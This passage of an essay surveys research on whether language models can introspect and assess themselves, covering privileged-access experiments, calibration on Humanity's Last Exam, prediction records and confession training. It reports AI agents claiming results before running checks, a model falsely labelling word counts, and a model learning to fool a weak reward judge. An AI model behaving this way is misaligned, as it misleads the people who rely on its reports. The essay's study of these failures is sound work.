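A model could still learn that "cat" usually goes to a certain expert, without monitoring anything. Geiping therefore gave less weight in training to answers that a simple table of usual experts would get right. The models learned to report much of their routing with varying accuracy, and the skill carried over to longer conversations. They could not learn to report what share of the routing weight the leading expert received.

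He also tested cases where the routing changed on its own while the text stayed the same. Two experts sometimes rank almost equally, and tiny rounding differences can then change which one comes first. The trained model could name one of the two but could only guess which had come first. When Geiping forced larger changes in the routing, models usually reported the new expert more often than chance, except when he had replaced the top expert with a completely random one.

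## Does an agent know more about itself than an observer does?

An agent may predict its own behavior well using only information that anyone could have, such as the table of usual experts in Geiping's experiment. Suppose an agent predicts whether it will fail each of 100 tasks and is right about 85 of them. If an observer who has studied the agent's record is also right about 85, the agent's score is no evidence that it knows anything about itself that she doesn't.

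If the observer had seen the same record and got only 70 right, the agent would seem to know something more. Without the record, she might have done worse just because she had less information. Nisbett and Wilson set a similar standard for people when they discounted correct reports that observers could match.

### The cost condition

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to illustrate privileged access, which is information an agent has about itself that an equally informed observer lacks. A person knows whether she is hungry without observing her own behaviour, while other people have to go by what she does and says.

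With a program, it is less clear what an observer lacks. She can copy the program, run it and record all its activations, so with unlimited computing power she might find out anything it could report. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a definition that accounts for this. An AI system introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The third party has no special knowledge of the situation, and the process can be imperfect. A model would qualify if it could easily report a setting that an outsider could find only through a long analysis of its activations.

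The definition is a reply to a looser one in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), by Comşa and Shanahan. They count a report as introspective if it describes an internal state accurately and the state helped cause the report. Song, Lederman and colleagues object that this includes too much. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he reads it and says he has a fever, his report is accurate and his fever helped cause it, but anyone else in the room could have learned about the fever the same way.

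Comşa and Shanahan's own example used a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its next word. A model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated this with four OpenAI and Google models, but sometimes asked for a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence. Whatever their actual temperature, the models nearly always said it was high after writing a crazy sentence and low after a factual one. Models judging their own sentences did no better than other models judging the same sentences, and none did better than guessing.

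Temperature is a hard test of introspection, however, because it acts on the network's output after the network has finished computing. A model can therefore detect it only through the words it has already produced. The result shows how a report can look introspective when it isn't, but it is weak evidence about what a model knows of the states inside its network.

### Can the input alone give the answer?

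The least informed observer sees only the input and knows nothing about the model. Singh and colleagues built such observers to re-examine two experiments in which models had seemed to report their own activations.

Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences describing everyday acts, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or hate her. They labelled each sentence according to the model's own activations and asked the model to label new ones. In one version, the labels came from a classifier trained to separate right acts from wrong ones, so the model could do well just by judging the act. Singh and colleagues shuffled the right and wrong labels before training the classifier, so the new labels still depended on the activations but no longer on the meaning of the sentences. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy then fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

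In the second experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models a false statement, for example that the capital of France is Rome. They used the model's activations to measure how strongly it held the belief it had learned (Paris) and the one in the prompt (Rome). They sorted each measurement into one of three classes, which the model had to predict. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", in the form the network uses before its first layer, so nothing in their input indicated a conflict between beliefs.

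| Correct predictions | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned belief: the model** | 46% | 48% |
| **Learned belief: names only** | 50% | 57% |
| **Belief from the prompt: the model** | 54% | 42% |
| **Belief from the prompt: names only** | 55% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on simple properties such as how common a name is. The models may not have done the same, but their scores are still not evidence of privileged access, because the classifiers matched them without access to the activations. Concept injection avoids this problem, since the text contains no trace of the injected concept.

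Privileged access alone would not meet Singh and colleagues' standard for introspection. A model also uses its own activations when it judges whether a film review is positive, and nobody would call that introspection.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, gave the observer much more information. They asked models about properties of answers they had not yet given. For example, a model that continues the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo" should say that the second character of its answer would be "o". The experiment had three steps:

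1. They fine-tuned a model on 30,000 questions of this kind about its own behaviour.
2. They fine-tuned a different model on the same number and mix of questions about the first model's behaviour.
3. They tested both on how well they predicted the first model, using six sets of tasks that neither had seen in training. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

| Model to be predicted | Its own accuracy | The observer's accuracy |
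|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Llama predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model, so general ability can't explain the difference. More training did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. For the older GPT-3.5, the advantage in self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points.

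Two further results suggest that the models used more than their training examples. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should predict a 70% chance that the second character of its answer is "a". The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so they did not show these probabilities. On a task of this kind, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after training on its own behaviour. When GPT-4o and Llama were instead trained on each other's behaviour, the error was 21.3 points.

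Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it how its behaviour had changed. On new questions where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

They speculate that a model works out its answer internally and then reads the property it was asked about from that answer. This would be consistent with the models' failure to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. The training also did not consistently improve the models' results on other tests of self-knowledge.

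The comparison leaves out an outsider who can run the model. That outsider can give it the original question and look at the second character of its answer, which takes no more computation than asking for a prediction. On a strict reading of the condition about computation, the model therefore has no privileged access here, although Song, Lederman and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that it does. Binder and colleagues do show that the model has an advantage over an observer who has studied its behaviour but can't run it.

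### A near-twin as the observer

Suppose a woman predicts what she will order in a restaurant better than a stranger who has read a list of her past orders. Her identical twin, who grew up eating the same food, might predict it just as well as she does. If so, her advantage over the stranger does not show that she has information only she could have. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and differ in many ways, so comparing their predictions is more like comparing the woman with the stranger than with her twin.

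Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made a comparison of this kind with 21 open models. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters and the largest 405 billion, and some differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. For two sentences S₁ and S₂ that differ in grammar, they calculated which one a model was more likely to produce:

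preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The researchers then asked the model questions such as which of two sentences was better English. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities more closely than they match a nearly identical model's.

A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. A second experiment, in which models chose the next word of a text, gave the same result, even for nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where no correct answer could lead the models to agree.

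The models could answer the questions, since they usually picked the grammatical sentence. Yet the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities in the grammar experiment was never above 0.25. One reason may be that the questions were about English and not about the model. A model that has learned the rules of grammar can say which sentence is better without using its own probabilities. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such answers do not report the model's probabilities, but weaker evidence that a model could not report them if asked.

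Comparing a model with a near-twin is a strict test of self-knowledge, but it leaves little room for the model to show an advantage. Suppose the near-twin gives the same answer as the model on 95 of 100 questions and always predicts that the model will answer as it would. It will be right 95 times, so the model can beat it by at most five. If an observer predicted the same way but agreed with the model on only 60 questions, the model could beat it by up to 40.

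### A benchmark in favour

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report privileged access in models that had no special training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- predict a particular word of one's own answer, such as the third;
- predict what one would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it;
- recognise which of several similar questions led to an answer one gave;
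- write clues from which a fresh copy of oneself can guess a secret word.

On average, the models tested predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). But the observers had no examples of the behaviour they had to predict, so they were not equally informed. The comparison also didn't control for similarity between the predictor and the model being predicted. In the clue game, for example, two copies of a model may succeed because they make the same associations. Nearly every model scored above 90% in that game anyway.

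Naphade and colleagues also found that when GPT-5.2 predicted how it would decide a dilemma after reasoning, its prediction was closer to its eventual choice than its immediate answer was. They take this as evidence that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. In Qwen3-32B, however, they found that asking for a prediction made the model spread its attention more widely over the text, which they suggest leads to a more careful analysis. A model that considers a dilemma more carefully may come closer to its reasoned choice without knowing anything about itself.

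### Looking where the models disagree

An experimenter can also ignore the model's reports and test whether its activations contain information that an observer's do not. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One classifier used the model's own activations as it processed the question, and others used a different model's activations for the same question. The main comparison used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

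Across all the questions, the classifier that used the model's own activations had no consistent advantage. Ashuach and colleagues point out that any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a signal that predicted one model's success usually predicted the other's too. To remove this effect, they tested the same classifiers only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

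On factual questions, all three models then had an advantage, which closed about 5% of the gap between the best observer's AUROC and a perfect score. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew deeper in the network, as one would expect if it came from the model's recall of particular facts. On mathematical questions there was no advantage, perhaps because a problem's difficulty depends on its structure, which any model can detect.

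The effect is small. Judging from the published figures, even the classifier reading the model's own activations had an AUROC of at most about 0.6 on the factual questions where the models disagreed. Using only these questions also puts the observer at a disadvantage, because a classifier reading the other model's activations may have learned that when that model seems to know a fact, the first model usually does too, which is always false on these questions. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how much private information a model has. Finding information in the activations also does not show that the model can use it, as Ferrara's experiments with altered activations made clear.

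### Why the results conflict

| Study | What had to be predicted | Observer | Advantage over the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song, Lederman and colleagues | The model's temperature | Other models, shown the same sentence | None |
| Binder and colleagues | A property of the model's answer | A different model, trained on the same kind of examples | 13 to 17 points for GPT-4o and Llama |
| Song, Mahowald and Hu | The model's preference between texts | Other models, including near-twins | None |
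| Naphade and colleagues | Words, choices and prompts | Other models without training | Better on average |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Whether the model would be right | Classifiers reading another model | Small, and only for disputed facts |

Differences in training explain some of the conflict. Before their special training, Binder and colleagues' models predicted themselves about as badly as always guessing the most common answer would have. This fits the finding of Song, Mahowald and Hu, who gave their models no such training. The training may have taught Binder and colleagues' models to use information they already had, much as training improved reports of preferences in Plunkett and colleagues' experiments.

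The studies also test different things. A model can work out the second character of its answer by starting to answer, which it has to do anyway. It never has to state the probability it assigns to a sentence, and may have no way to put that probability into words. Whether it will get a mathematical problem right depends largely on the problem, so an observer can judge that equally well.

The choice of observer also matters, and none of these studies combines the strictest controls. A better test would train two nearly identical agents on the behaviour of one of them, then compare how well each predicts that agent's answers to questions the two answer differently. If the agent that produced the behaviour still did better, neither similarity nor training examples could explain its advantage.

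### Opting out

Animals can't describe their mental states, so psychologists test whether animals act on them. In an opt-out test, an animal can decline a trial and take a small but certain reward instead. Robert Hampton ran such a test with rhesus monkeys in 2001. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, could often choose whether to take a memory test. On other trials it had to take the test. The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, which suggests that they tended to decline when they had forgotten the picture. They had to choose before the test pictures appeared, so they could not have been reacting to how hard those pictures looked.

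The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that such results don't require self-monitoring. On his reading, an animal that finds a trial difficult only weakly expects to get the larger reward, so the certain reward attracts it more. A monkey with a faint memory of a picture would then decline the test without representing its memory as faint. It might still be using information that an observer lacks, because the observer can't see how faint the memory is. Opt-out tests can therefore be evidence of privileged access even if Carruthers is right that they don't establish self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues note that progress in this debate eventually required evidence from the brain as well as behaviour.

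### Handing over questions

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the idea for language models, partly because they are trained on so much human writing about inner life that they can produce convincing reports without introspection. In his Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate try to get as many questions right as possible. The model sees how the teammate did on 50 questions, then chooses whether to answer each new question or hand it over. If the model can predict its own mistakes, it should hand over the questions it is likely to miss. Ackerman had already tested the model on these questions, so he knew which ones it tended to get wrong.

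A model might instead hand over any question that looks hard. Ackerman therefore used partial correlation, which measures the relationship between two variables after removing what other factors explain. He controlled for features such as the question's subject and length and, in some sets, how difficult people found it. For some models, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

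Many of the models still answered more often when they had been right before, but the highest partial correlation was about 0.3. When the model's earlier uncertainty replaced its earlier success in the analysis, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat both the model and the teammate working alone, which happened on two of the four sets of questions, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

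Ackerman found no significant difference between factual questions and questions that required scientific reasoning (p = 0.32), or between multiple-choice and short answers (p = 0.08). His interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, had seemed to show a large difference, with delegation improving the accuracy of 8 of 11 models on multiple-choice reasoning questions but of only 2 on short factual ones. He attributed much of that difference to models that delegated too much or too little, or changed correct answers to wrong ones. The later result is a little surprising because Ashuach and colleagues found private information only for factual questions. The models they tested were much smaller, which could explain the discrepancy, but models may also have this information and make little use of it.

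Surface features often predicted delegation at least as well as the models' own earlier results, and they sometimes misled the models. Several models delegated more of the questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Ackerman acknowledges that he may not have removed every such cue, and that developers may have trained some models to recognize the kinds of question they are bad at. His controls are also weaker than a comparison with an equally informed observer, because he did not train a second model on the first one's record to predict which questions the first would miss. Ashuach and colleagues found that, across all questions, one model's activations predict another model's mistakes about as well as that model's own activations do, so such an observer's predictions might account for much of the remaining correlation.

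Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can predict its own answers. He tells the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks for a different one. A model that can predict its usual answer can avoid it. Since a model may change its answer merely because the prompt is different, in other trials he tells it that its answer was lost and asks it to choose again. If the model changes 20% of its answers when told they were lost and 44% when told they were wrong, its score is (44 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or 0.3.

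Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Some may have succeeded by answering more randomly, but for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, none of the alternative strategies Ackerman tested explained the results on both sets of questions. All the models he could check were more likely to change answers they had first been unsure of, whereas a model that could predict its answers should have found the ones it was sure of easiest to avoid.

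## What does tracking self-assessments over time add?

Ackerman tested each model once, so his results can't show whether a model would hand over the right questions more often after learning which ones it had missed. A tester who repeats the same kind of test in every period can see whether an agent's self-assessments respond to feedback, and whether they get better or worse.

She can often do this without knowing exactly how good the self-assessments are. Suppose a strict marker wrongly rejects one in 20 of an agent's correct answers. Of the claims the agent makes with 90% confidence, 84% are correct in spring and 90% in autumn, but the marker records 79.8% and 85.5%. Both figures are too low, but the recorded improvement of 5.7 points is close to the true improvement of 6. The comparison works only if the marker is equally strict both times.

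Better calibration may reflect very little learning, because an agent told its average success rate can repeat that figure from then on. The tester should therefore track discrimination as well.

### Keeping the record

A sound record needs four rules:

1. The agent states each prediction, with a probability, before anyone knows the outcome, and the tester stores it where the agent can't change it.
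2. The tester decides in advance how she will score the predictions, including those with unclear outcomes.
3. She scores every prediction, and counts the questions that the agent refuses to answer.
4. In each period, she draws new questions at random from the same large pool.

The first rule matters because memory is less reliable than a record. For example, the students who changed their minds about busing remembered holding their new opinion all along.

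Breaking the third rule can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. If 84 of 100 claims come true and the tester discards 7 of the 16 failures as unclear, the success rate rises from 84% to 90% (84 out of 93). The way refusals are counted can have a much larger effect. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports how Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when another Claude model answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. A tester who switched from one rule to the other partway through a series would record a large change in a model that had stayed the same.

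### How many claims does a comparison need?

Suppose an agent makes 100 claims with 90% confidence in each of two periods, and 84 come true in the first and 90 in the second. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 100 + 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.047

The 95% confidence interval for the change therefore runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 15. An agent that had not changed would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about one time in five.

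To find out how many claims she needs, the tester chooses how often she is willing to be wrong. If she accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change that did not happen, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one, the number per period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For success rates of 84% and 90%, n is about 490 claims per period. With only 100, she would detect a real change of this size about a quarter of the time.

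| Success rate in the first period | Success rate in the second period | Claims needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 90% | about 140 |
| 84% | 90% | about 490 |
| 87% | 90% | about 1,770 |

The 490 claims needed per period must all be made at 90% confidence, so an agent that states 90% on one question in ten would have to answer about 4,900 questions per period. The calculation also assumes that the claims are right or wrong independently of one another.

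Tracking an agent over many months can also make feedback seem to work even if it has no effect. If an agent makes 100 claims a month for a year, and each claim has a 90% chance of being right, its success rate in its worst month will be about 85%. If the tester gives it feedback after that month, its success rate will probably return to about 90%, as it would have without the feedback, and the tester may wrongly credit the feedback. The tester can avoid this mistake by fixing the date of the feedback in advance or, better, by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a group of agents.

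### What people learn from feedback

Weather forecasters are the best-known example of good calibration. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American forecasters gave a probability of rain, it rained about that often. Feedback may explain this, since forecasters learn the outcome within a day or so, but the forecasters studied were also experienced already and had computer forecasts to guide them.

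A Dutch experiment in the early 1980s comes closer to a test of feedback. Forecasters at Zierikzee gave probabilities for wind, visibility and rain, and in the first year these were too high. The forecasters then received a detailed report on their results. Murphy and his colleague Daan found that the second year's forecasts were better and much less inflated. The experiment had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from a year's practice.

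Forecasting tournaments have used comparison groups. From 2011, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped run the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of political and economic events. The organisers randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probabilistic reasoning, and this group had better Brier scores than the untrained volunteers. Practice can't explain the difference, because both groups forecast throughout. But the result is evidence about training, and weaker evidence about feedback alone.

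Tetlock also described the habits of the best forecasters, such as asking how a forecast might turn out wrong. Schwarz (2026), in *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness*, looked for these habits in the written reasoning of AI forecasters on 1,367 questions. Asking how a forecast might be wrong was among the three most prominent habits in 37.8% of the explanations by the most accurate agent, which his own company had built, compared with 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Schwarz says he doesn't know whether the habit caused the better forecasts. An agent can also list possible errors without using the list, so anyone counting such lists over time would need to track accuracy too.

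### Calibration across model generations

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the first data in a series of self-assessments by language models. Experts in over a hundred subjects wrote the exam's 2,500 difficult questions for the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Each model gives an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and another model, o3-mini, marks the answers. The calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and success rate, so large gaps count for more than in a simple average.

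Scale AI has published the same figures for later models. The next table combines the original paper's figures with GPT-5's from the August 2025 version of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard and the May 2026 results reproduced in Wikipedia's article on the exam. The last column is the sum of the previous two.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
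|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 2.7% | 89 | about 92% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 25.3% | 50 | about 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2026 | 44.3% | 38 | about 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 4.1% | 84 | about 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 36.2% | 47 | about 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 4.6% | 88 | about 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | about 97% |

The error has fallen a lot for all three companies, but much of the drop could have happened without better self-assessment. A model that always states 92% confidence has an error of about 89 points when it is right 3% of the time and 48 points when it is right 44% of the time. Gemini's accuracy rose by 42 points and its error fell by only 37, so greater accuracy could account for the whole drop.

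The last column helps separate the two. The gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy can't exceed its calibration error, so accuracy plus calibration error is an upper limit on average confidence. GPT-5's average confidence was at most about 75%, while GPT-4o's calibration error is so high that its average confidence must have been above 80%. GPT-5 was therefore less confident than GPT-4o as well as more accurate. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro, however, calibration error fell by 12 points while accuracy rose by 19, so the drop in error isn't evidence that confidence became more cautious.

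Comparing models with the same accuracy avoids this difficulty. By autumn 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page had an entry with an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy and an error of 51. The most accurate entry was right 54.8% of the time and had an error of 39. Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the newest models on the list, had an accuracy of 46.1% but no published calibration error. Progress has not been steady either, since an entry from August 2025 already had an error of 34 with an accuracy of only 20.3%.

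The choice of questions exaggerates the improvement too. The organisers tested each proposed question on several leading models and kept it only if the models got it wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than guessing. This left questions that the models of 2024 got wrong, often with high confidence. The organisers didn't screen the questions against later models, so those models might have done somewhat better even with the same self-knowledge.

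### When the test or the agent changes

A model's measured calibration depends partly on whether the exam's questions and answers are correct. *HLE-Verified* (2026) tested the same models on the original exam and on a version with corrected questions and answers. Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56 to 49 on the whole exam. On the revised items alone, it fell from 74 to 45, while accuracy rose by almost the same amount, from 19% to 49%. The model was probably about equally confident both times, but many of its right answers had been marked wrong on the original exam.

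In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a version of the exam with further corrections and harder questions in place of some of the easy ones. Anyone who continues the series on a new version needs to run some of the old models on it too, to measure how much of the change in results comes from the questions.

The agent also changes over time. Each row of the table describes a different model, so the series shows how companies' products have changed but can't show that any one model learned from feedback. The developer of a commercial system may also replace the model without changing its name. A tester who wants to follow one agent has to keep the version fixed or run the old and new versions side by side for one period.

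The agent may also learn the test. According to a University of Sydney article (2026), developers use benchmarks to tune their models for leaderboards. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on every question and is right 30% of the time, a gap of 50 points. It then learns the answers to a fifth of the questions and gives them with 95% confidence, a gap of 5 points. The average gap falls to 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 5, or 41 points, although the model assesses itself no better on the other questions. Scale Labs keeps a private set of questions to detect such learning, but it doesn't publish models' results on them.

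An agent can make its own prediction come true. A student who predicts that she will score 60% may stop revising once she thinks she has reached that level, and a program that can read its earlier prediction may simply follow it. The tester can hide a program's predictions from it. A person may remember theirs, so the tester can instead ask for predictions before only a random half of the tasks and check whether the person behaves differently on those.

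### A proposed test across sessions

A proposal that two authors posted online in August 2026 combines a prediction record with the comparison between an agent and an observer. It requires an AI system that keeps memories between sessions while its underlying model stays the same. The system predicts its own later choices, such as whether it will decline a certain task or keep its position when someone pushes back. The testers then hide the predictions from the system.

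The system predicts its own choices in later sessions. Observers predict the same choices from records of the system's past sessions, without seeing its predictions. They receive more of this history than the system retains. In the later sessions, the testers set up the situations and record what the system does. The result is the system's accuracy minus the observers'.

Nobody has run this test. The authors give a 65% chance that such a system would beat the observers, and a 70% chance that its advantage would shrink as the interval grew longer. They disclose an interest because they also wrote the preregistration (a plan published before any results) that contains the design. The proposal describes one of the two, who drafted it, as a digital entity with memory across sessions, which is the kind of system the test would examine.

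Giving the observers extra history makes a win for the system more convincing, but it makes a loss harder to interpret, since the observers may have won only because they knew more. Even a win may not show that the system knows anything about how it develops. When asked which of two options it will choose next week, it can choose one now and report that, and it will be right if its preferences don't change. Choices that change between sessions would therefore be more informative.

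The test would also need many predictions. Suppose the system is right 75% of the time and the observers 70%, and on a quarter of the items only one of the two is right. Detecting that difference with the same error rates as before takes about 780 items.

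## When does a self-assessment come with evidence that others can check?

Several hundred predictions can show how far to trust an agent's self-assessments in general. But people often have to decide whether to trust a single statement, such as "I have finished the task" or "I followed all the instructions". That is easier if the agent says where to find the evidence.

### What the agent has to state

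In an evidence-linked self-assessment, the agent states four things for every claim it makes:

1. the scope, meaning the events and the period that the claim covers;
2. the record that supports it;
3. a check that could refute it;
4. who ran that check.

The third item rules out evidence that would look the same if the claim were false, such as the jester's stories in Titelbaum's example. The fourth shows whether only the agent has checked its work. An agent may run a check itself, but someone else has to be able to repeat it.

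The claim "I monitor 99% of my reasoning" comes with none of these four things. The agent that made 10,000 decisions could replace it with two claims that come with all of them.

| | Keeping records | Noticing errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | "I logged 9,900 of 10,000 decisions" | "I flagged 80 of 400 errors" |
| **Scope** | This batch of decisions | The errors in this batch |
| **Record** | The log | The dated list of flags |
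| **Check that could refute it** | Compare the log with outside records of all the decisions | Audit all 10,000 decisions and count the errors without a flag |
| **Who ran the check** | The auditor | The auditor |

The 99% figure now describes only the agent's record-keeping. The agent can claim to have noticed only 20% of its errors, and only in one batch of decisions rather than in all its reasoning. If the 400 errors are typical, it probably notices between 16% and 24% of its errors in further decisions of the same kind. The claim doesn't cover the steps that led to each decision, because nobody recorded them.

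The smaller claim is still more useful to someone who relies on the agent. She learns that the agent misses four out of five errors, so she needs another way to catch them.

### Students who had to show their work

Sharma, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Student Self-Assessment against Viva-Demonstrated Mastery in a Large First-Year Programming Course*, studied a course at an institute in India where teaching assistants checked every task that students claimed to have completed. The 203 engineering students worked through 60 programming tasks, from printing a line of text to implementing an encryption method. They recorded completed tasks on a dashboard, then demonstrated each one. The code had to run and produce the right output, and the student had to answer a question about it.

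The students reported 11,093 tasks and never managed to demonstrate 208 of them, so 1.9% of their claims were unsupported. This rate may be low partly because the claims were specific and the students knew someone would check them. It is also low because students could retry as often as they liked, and the course kept only the final result. A student who reported a task too early and passed on her third attempt therefore counts as having been right.

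Although 98.1% of all claims were true, the 208 unsupported claims came from 44 of the students and all concerned the last and hardest nine tasks, where the rate of unsupported claims averaged 17.6%. Someone who relied on the overall figure to judge a claim about those tasks would have been far too confident.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that teachers could save time by checking only the tasks where claims are most likely to fail. Checking every reported task once takes about 550 to 920 hours, at three to five minutes each. The last nine tasks account for roughly a tenth of the reports. But the researchers used the same data to find where errors begin, so that point might be different in another course. Students might also claim easy tasks more freely if they knew nobody would check them.

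People who make an unsupported claim are not always mistaken about themselves. Students earned points towards the course grade for these tasks, and a public leaderboard showed their standing, so some may have claimed a task in the hope of passing later. But points alone don't seem to have led to false claims. An easy reading task was worth 25 points, the most for any task, and all 195 students who claimed it could demonstrate it.

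The teaching assistants never examined the 1,087 tasks that students did not report. The students therefore reported somewhere between 90.9% (10,885 of 11,972) and 100% of the tasks they had mastered, depending on how many of the unreported tasks they could have done. The study gives a good estimate of how accurate the reports were, but it can't show how many abilities the students failed to recognise.

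### Results announced before the test

An agent can make a claim without running a check that is available to it. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave AI agents five research problems taken from papers published in 2025. It kept the data, the older methods and the scoring programs but removed each paper's own solution. The agents could run the scoring programs at any time.

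In one run, an agent based on GPT-5 was trying to improve how a program learns by trial and error. After changing the code, it wrote "Returns should improve substantially", but the returns (the program's scores) were close to zero. Later it wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when the average return was about 17, compared with 3,395 for an existing method. It made these statements after editing code or starting a job, rather than after seeing a result. Garikaparthi and colleagues noticed subtler forms of this in many other runs but did not count them.

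This agent was overconfident, like the coding agents that expected to succeed. But a reader could also mistake its second statement for a finding. If the agent had been required to name a record and say who had run the check, it could not have done either.

A record does not help if the agent explains it away. In another run, an agent kept waiting for a training program that had crashed. The program's log had stopped changing at 12:57. The agent looked at the log at least six times that evening and noticed that the time was stuck, but assumed the program was saving up its output. Someone else who saw the log might have realized the program had crashed, which is a reason for agents to pass on the record as well as their reading of it.

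### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report its own violations. After answering a user, the model receives a further instruction to write a confession. It lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, gives its evidence and mentions anything it was unsure about. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a fault.

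In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a number after each sentence as if it had counted the words. It labelled the first sentence "12", but as published that sentence has 11 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement, which a reader can check by counting the words.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. That is not the share of violations it missed, which depends on how often it broke instructions. If it did so with probability v, then

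coverage = 1 − 0.044 ÷ v

A model that broke instructions half the time would have confessed to about 91% of its violations, compared with 56% for a model that broke them 10% of the time.

Readers also need the rate of false confessions to interpret the 4.4%. OpenAI counts a confession as false if the model had complied. In the text of its announcement, OpenAI gives no rate for these and says only that errors in confessions are typically harmless and come from honest confusion.

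A second experiment has a clearer denominator. OpenAI deliberately trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model learned to fool the judge in its main answers, and their true accuracy fell. Yet by the end of training, it confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had not complied. The judge for the confessions was just as easy to fool, but confessing was apparently easier for the model.

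OpenAI thinks a true account is usually easier to produce than an invented one that will convince a judge. This is plausible when the fault is easy to point out. If a model confesses that a sentence has the wrong length, the judge only has to check that sentence, but if it claims to have complied with everything, the judge has to check the whole answer. A model that learned which faults its judge overlooks could therefore leave them out of its confession without losing reward.

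Almost all the missed confessions in OpenAI's tests had innocent causes, either ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. Training a model to be honest encourages it to report the errors it has noticed, but it can't report the others. A confession has one advantage over the chains of thought in the planted-hint experiments, because it answers a direct question about what the model did.

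A later proposal, *Split Personality Training* (2026), puts the honest reporter in an add-on adapter that stays switched off while the model writes its main answers, so training the reporter can't change them. Confession training alters the same weights that produce the main answers, so in theory it could make those answers worse. But keeping the reporter separate gives outsiders no more evidence that its reports are true.

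### A company's figure for its AI's work

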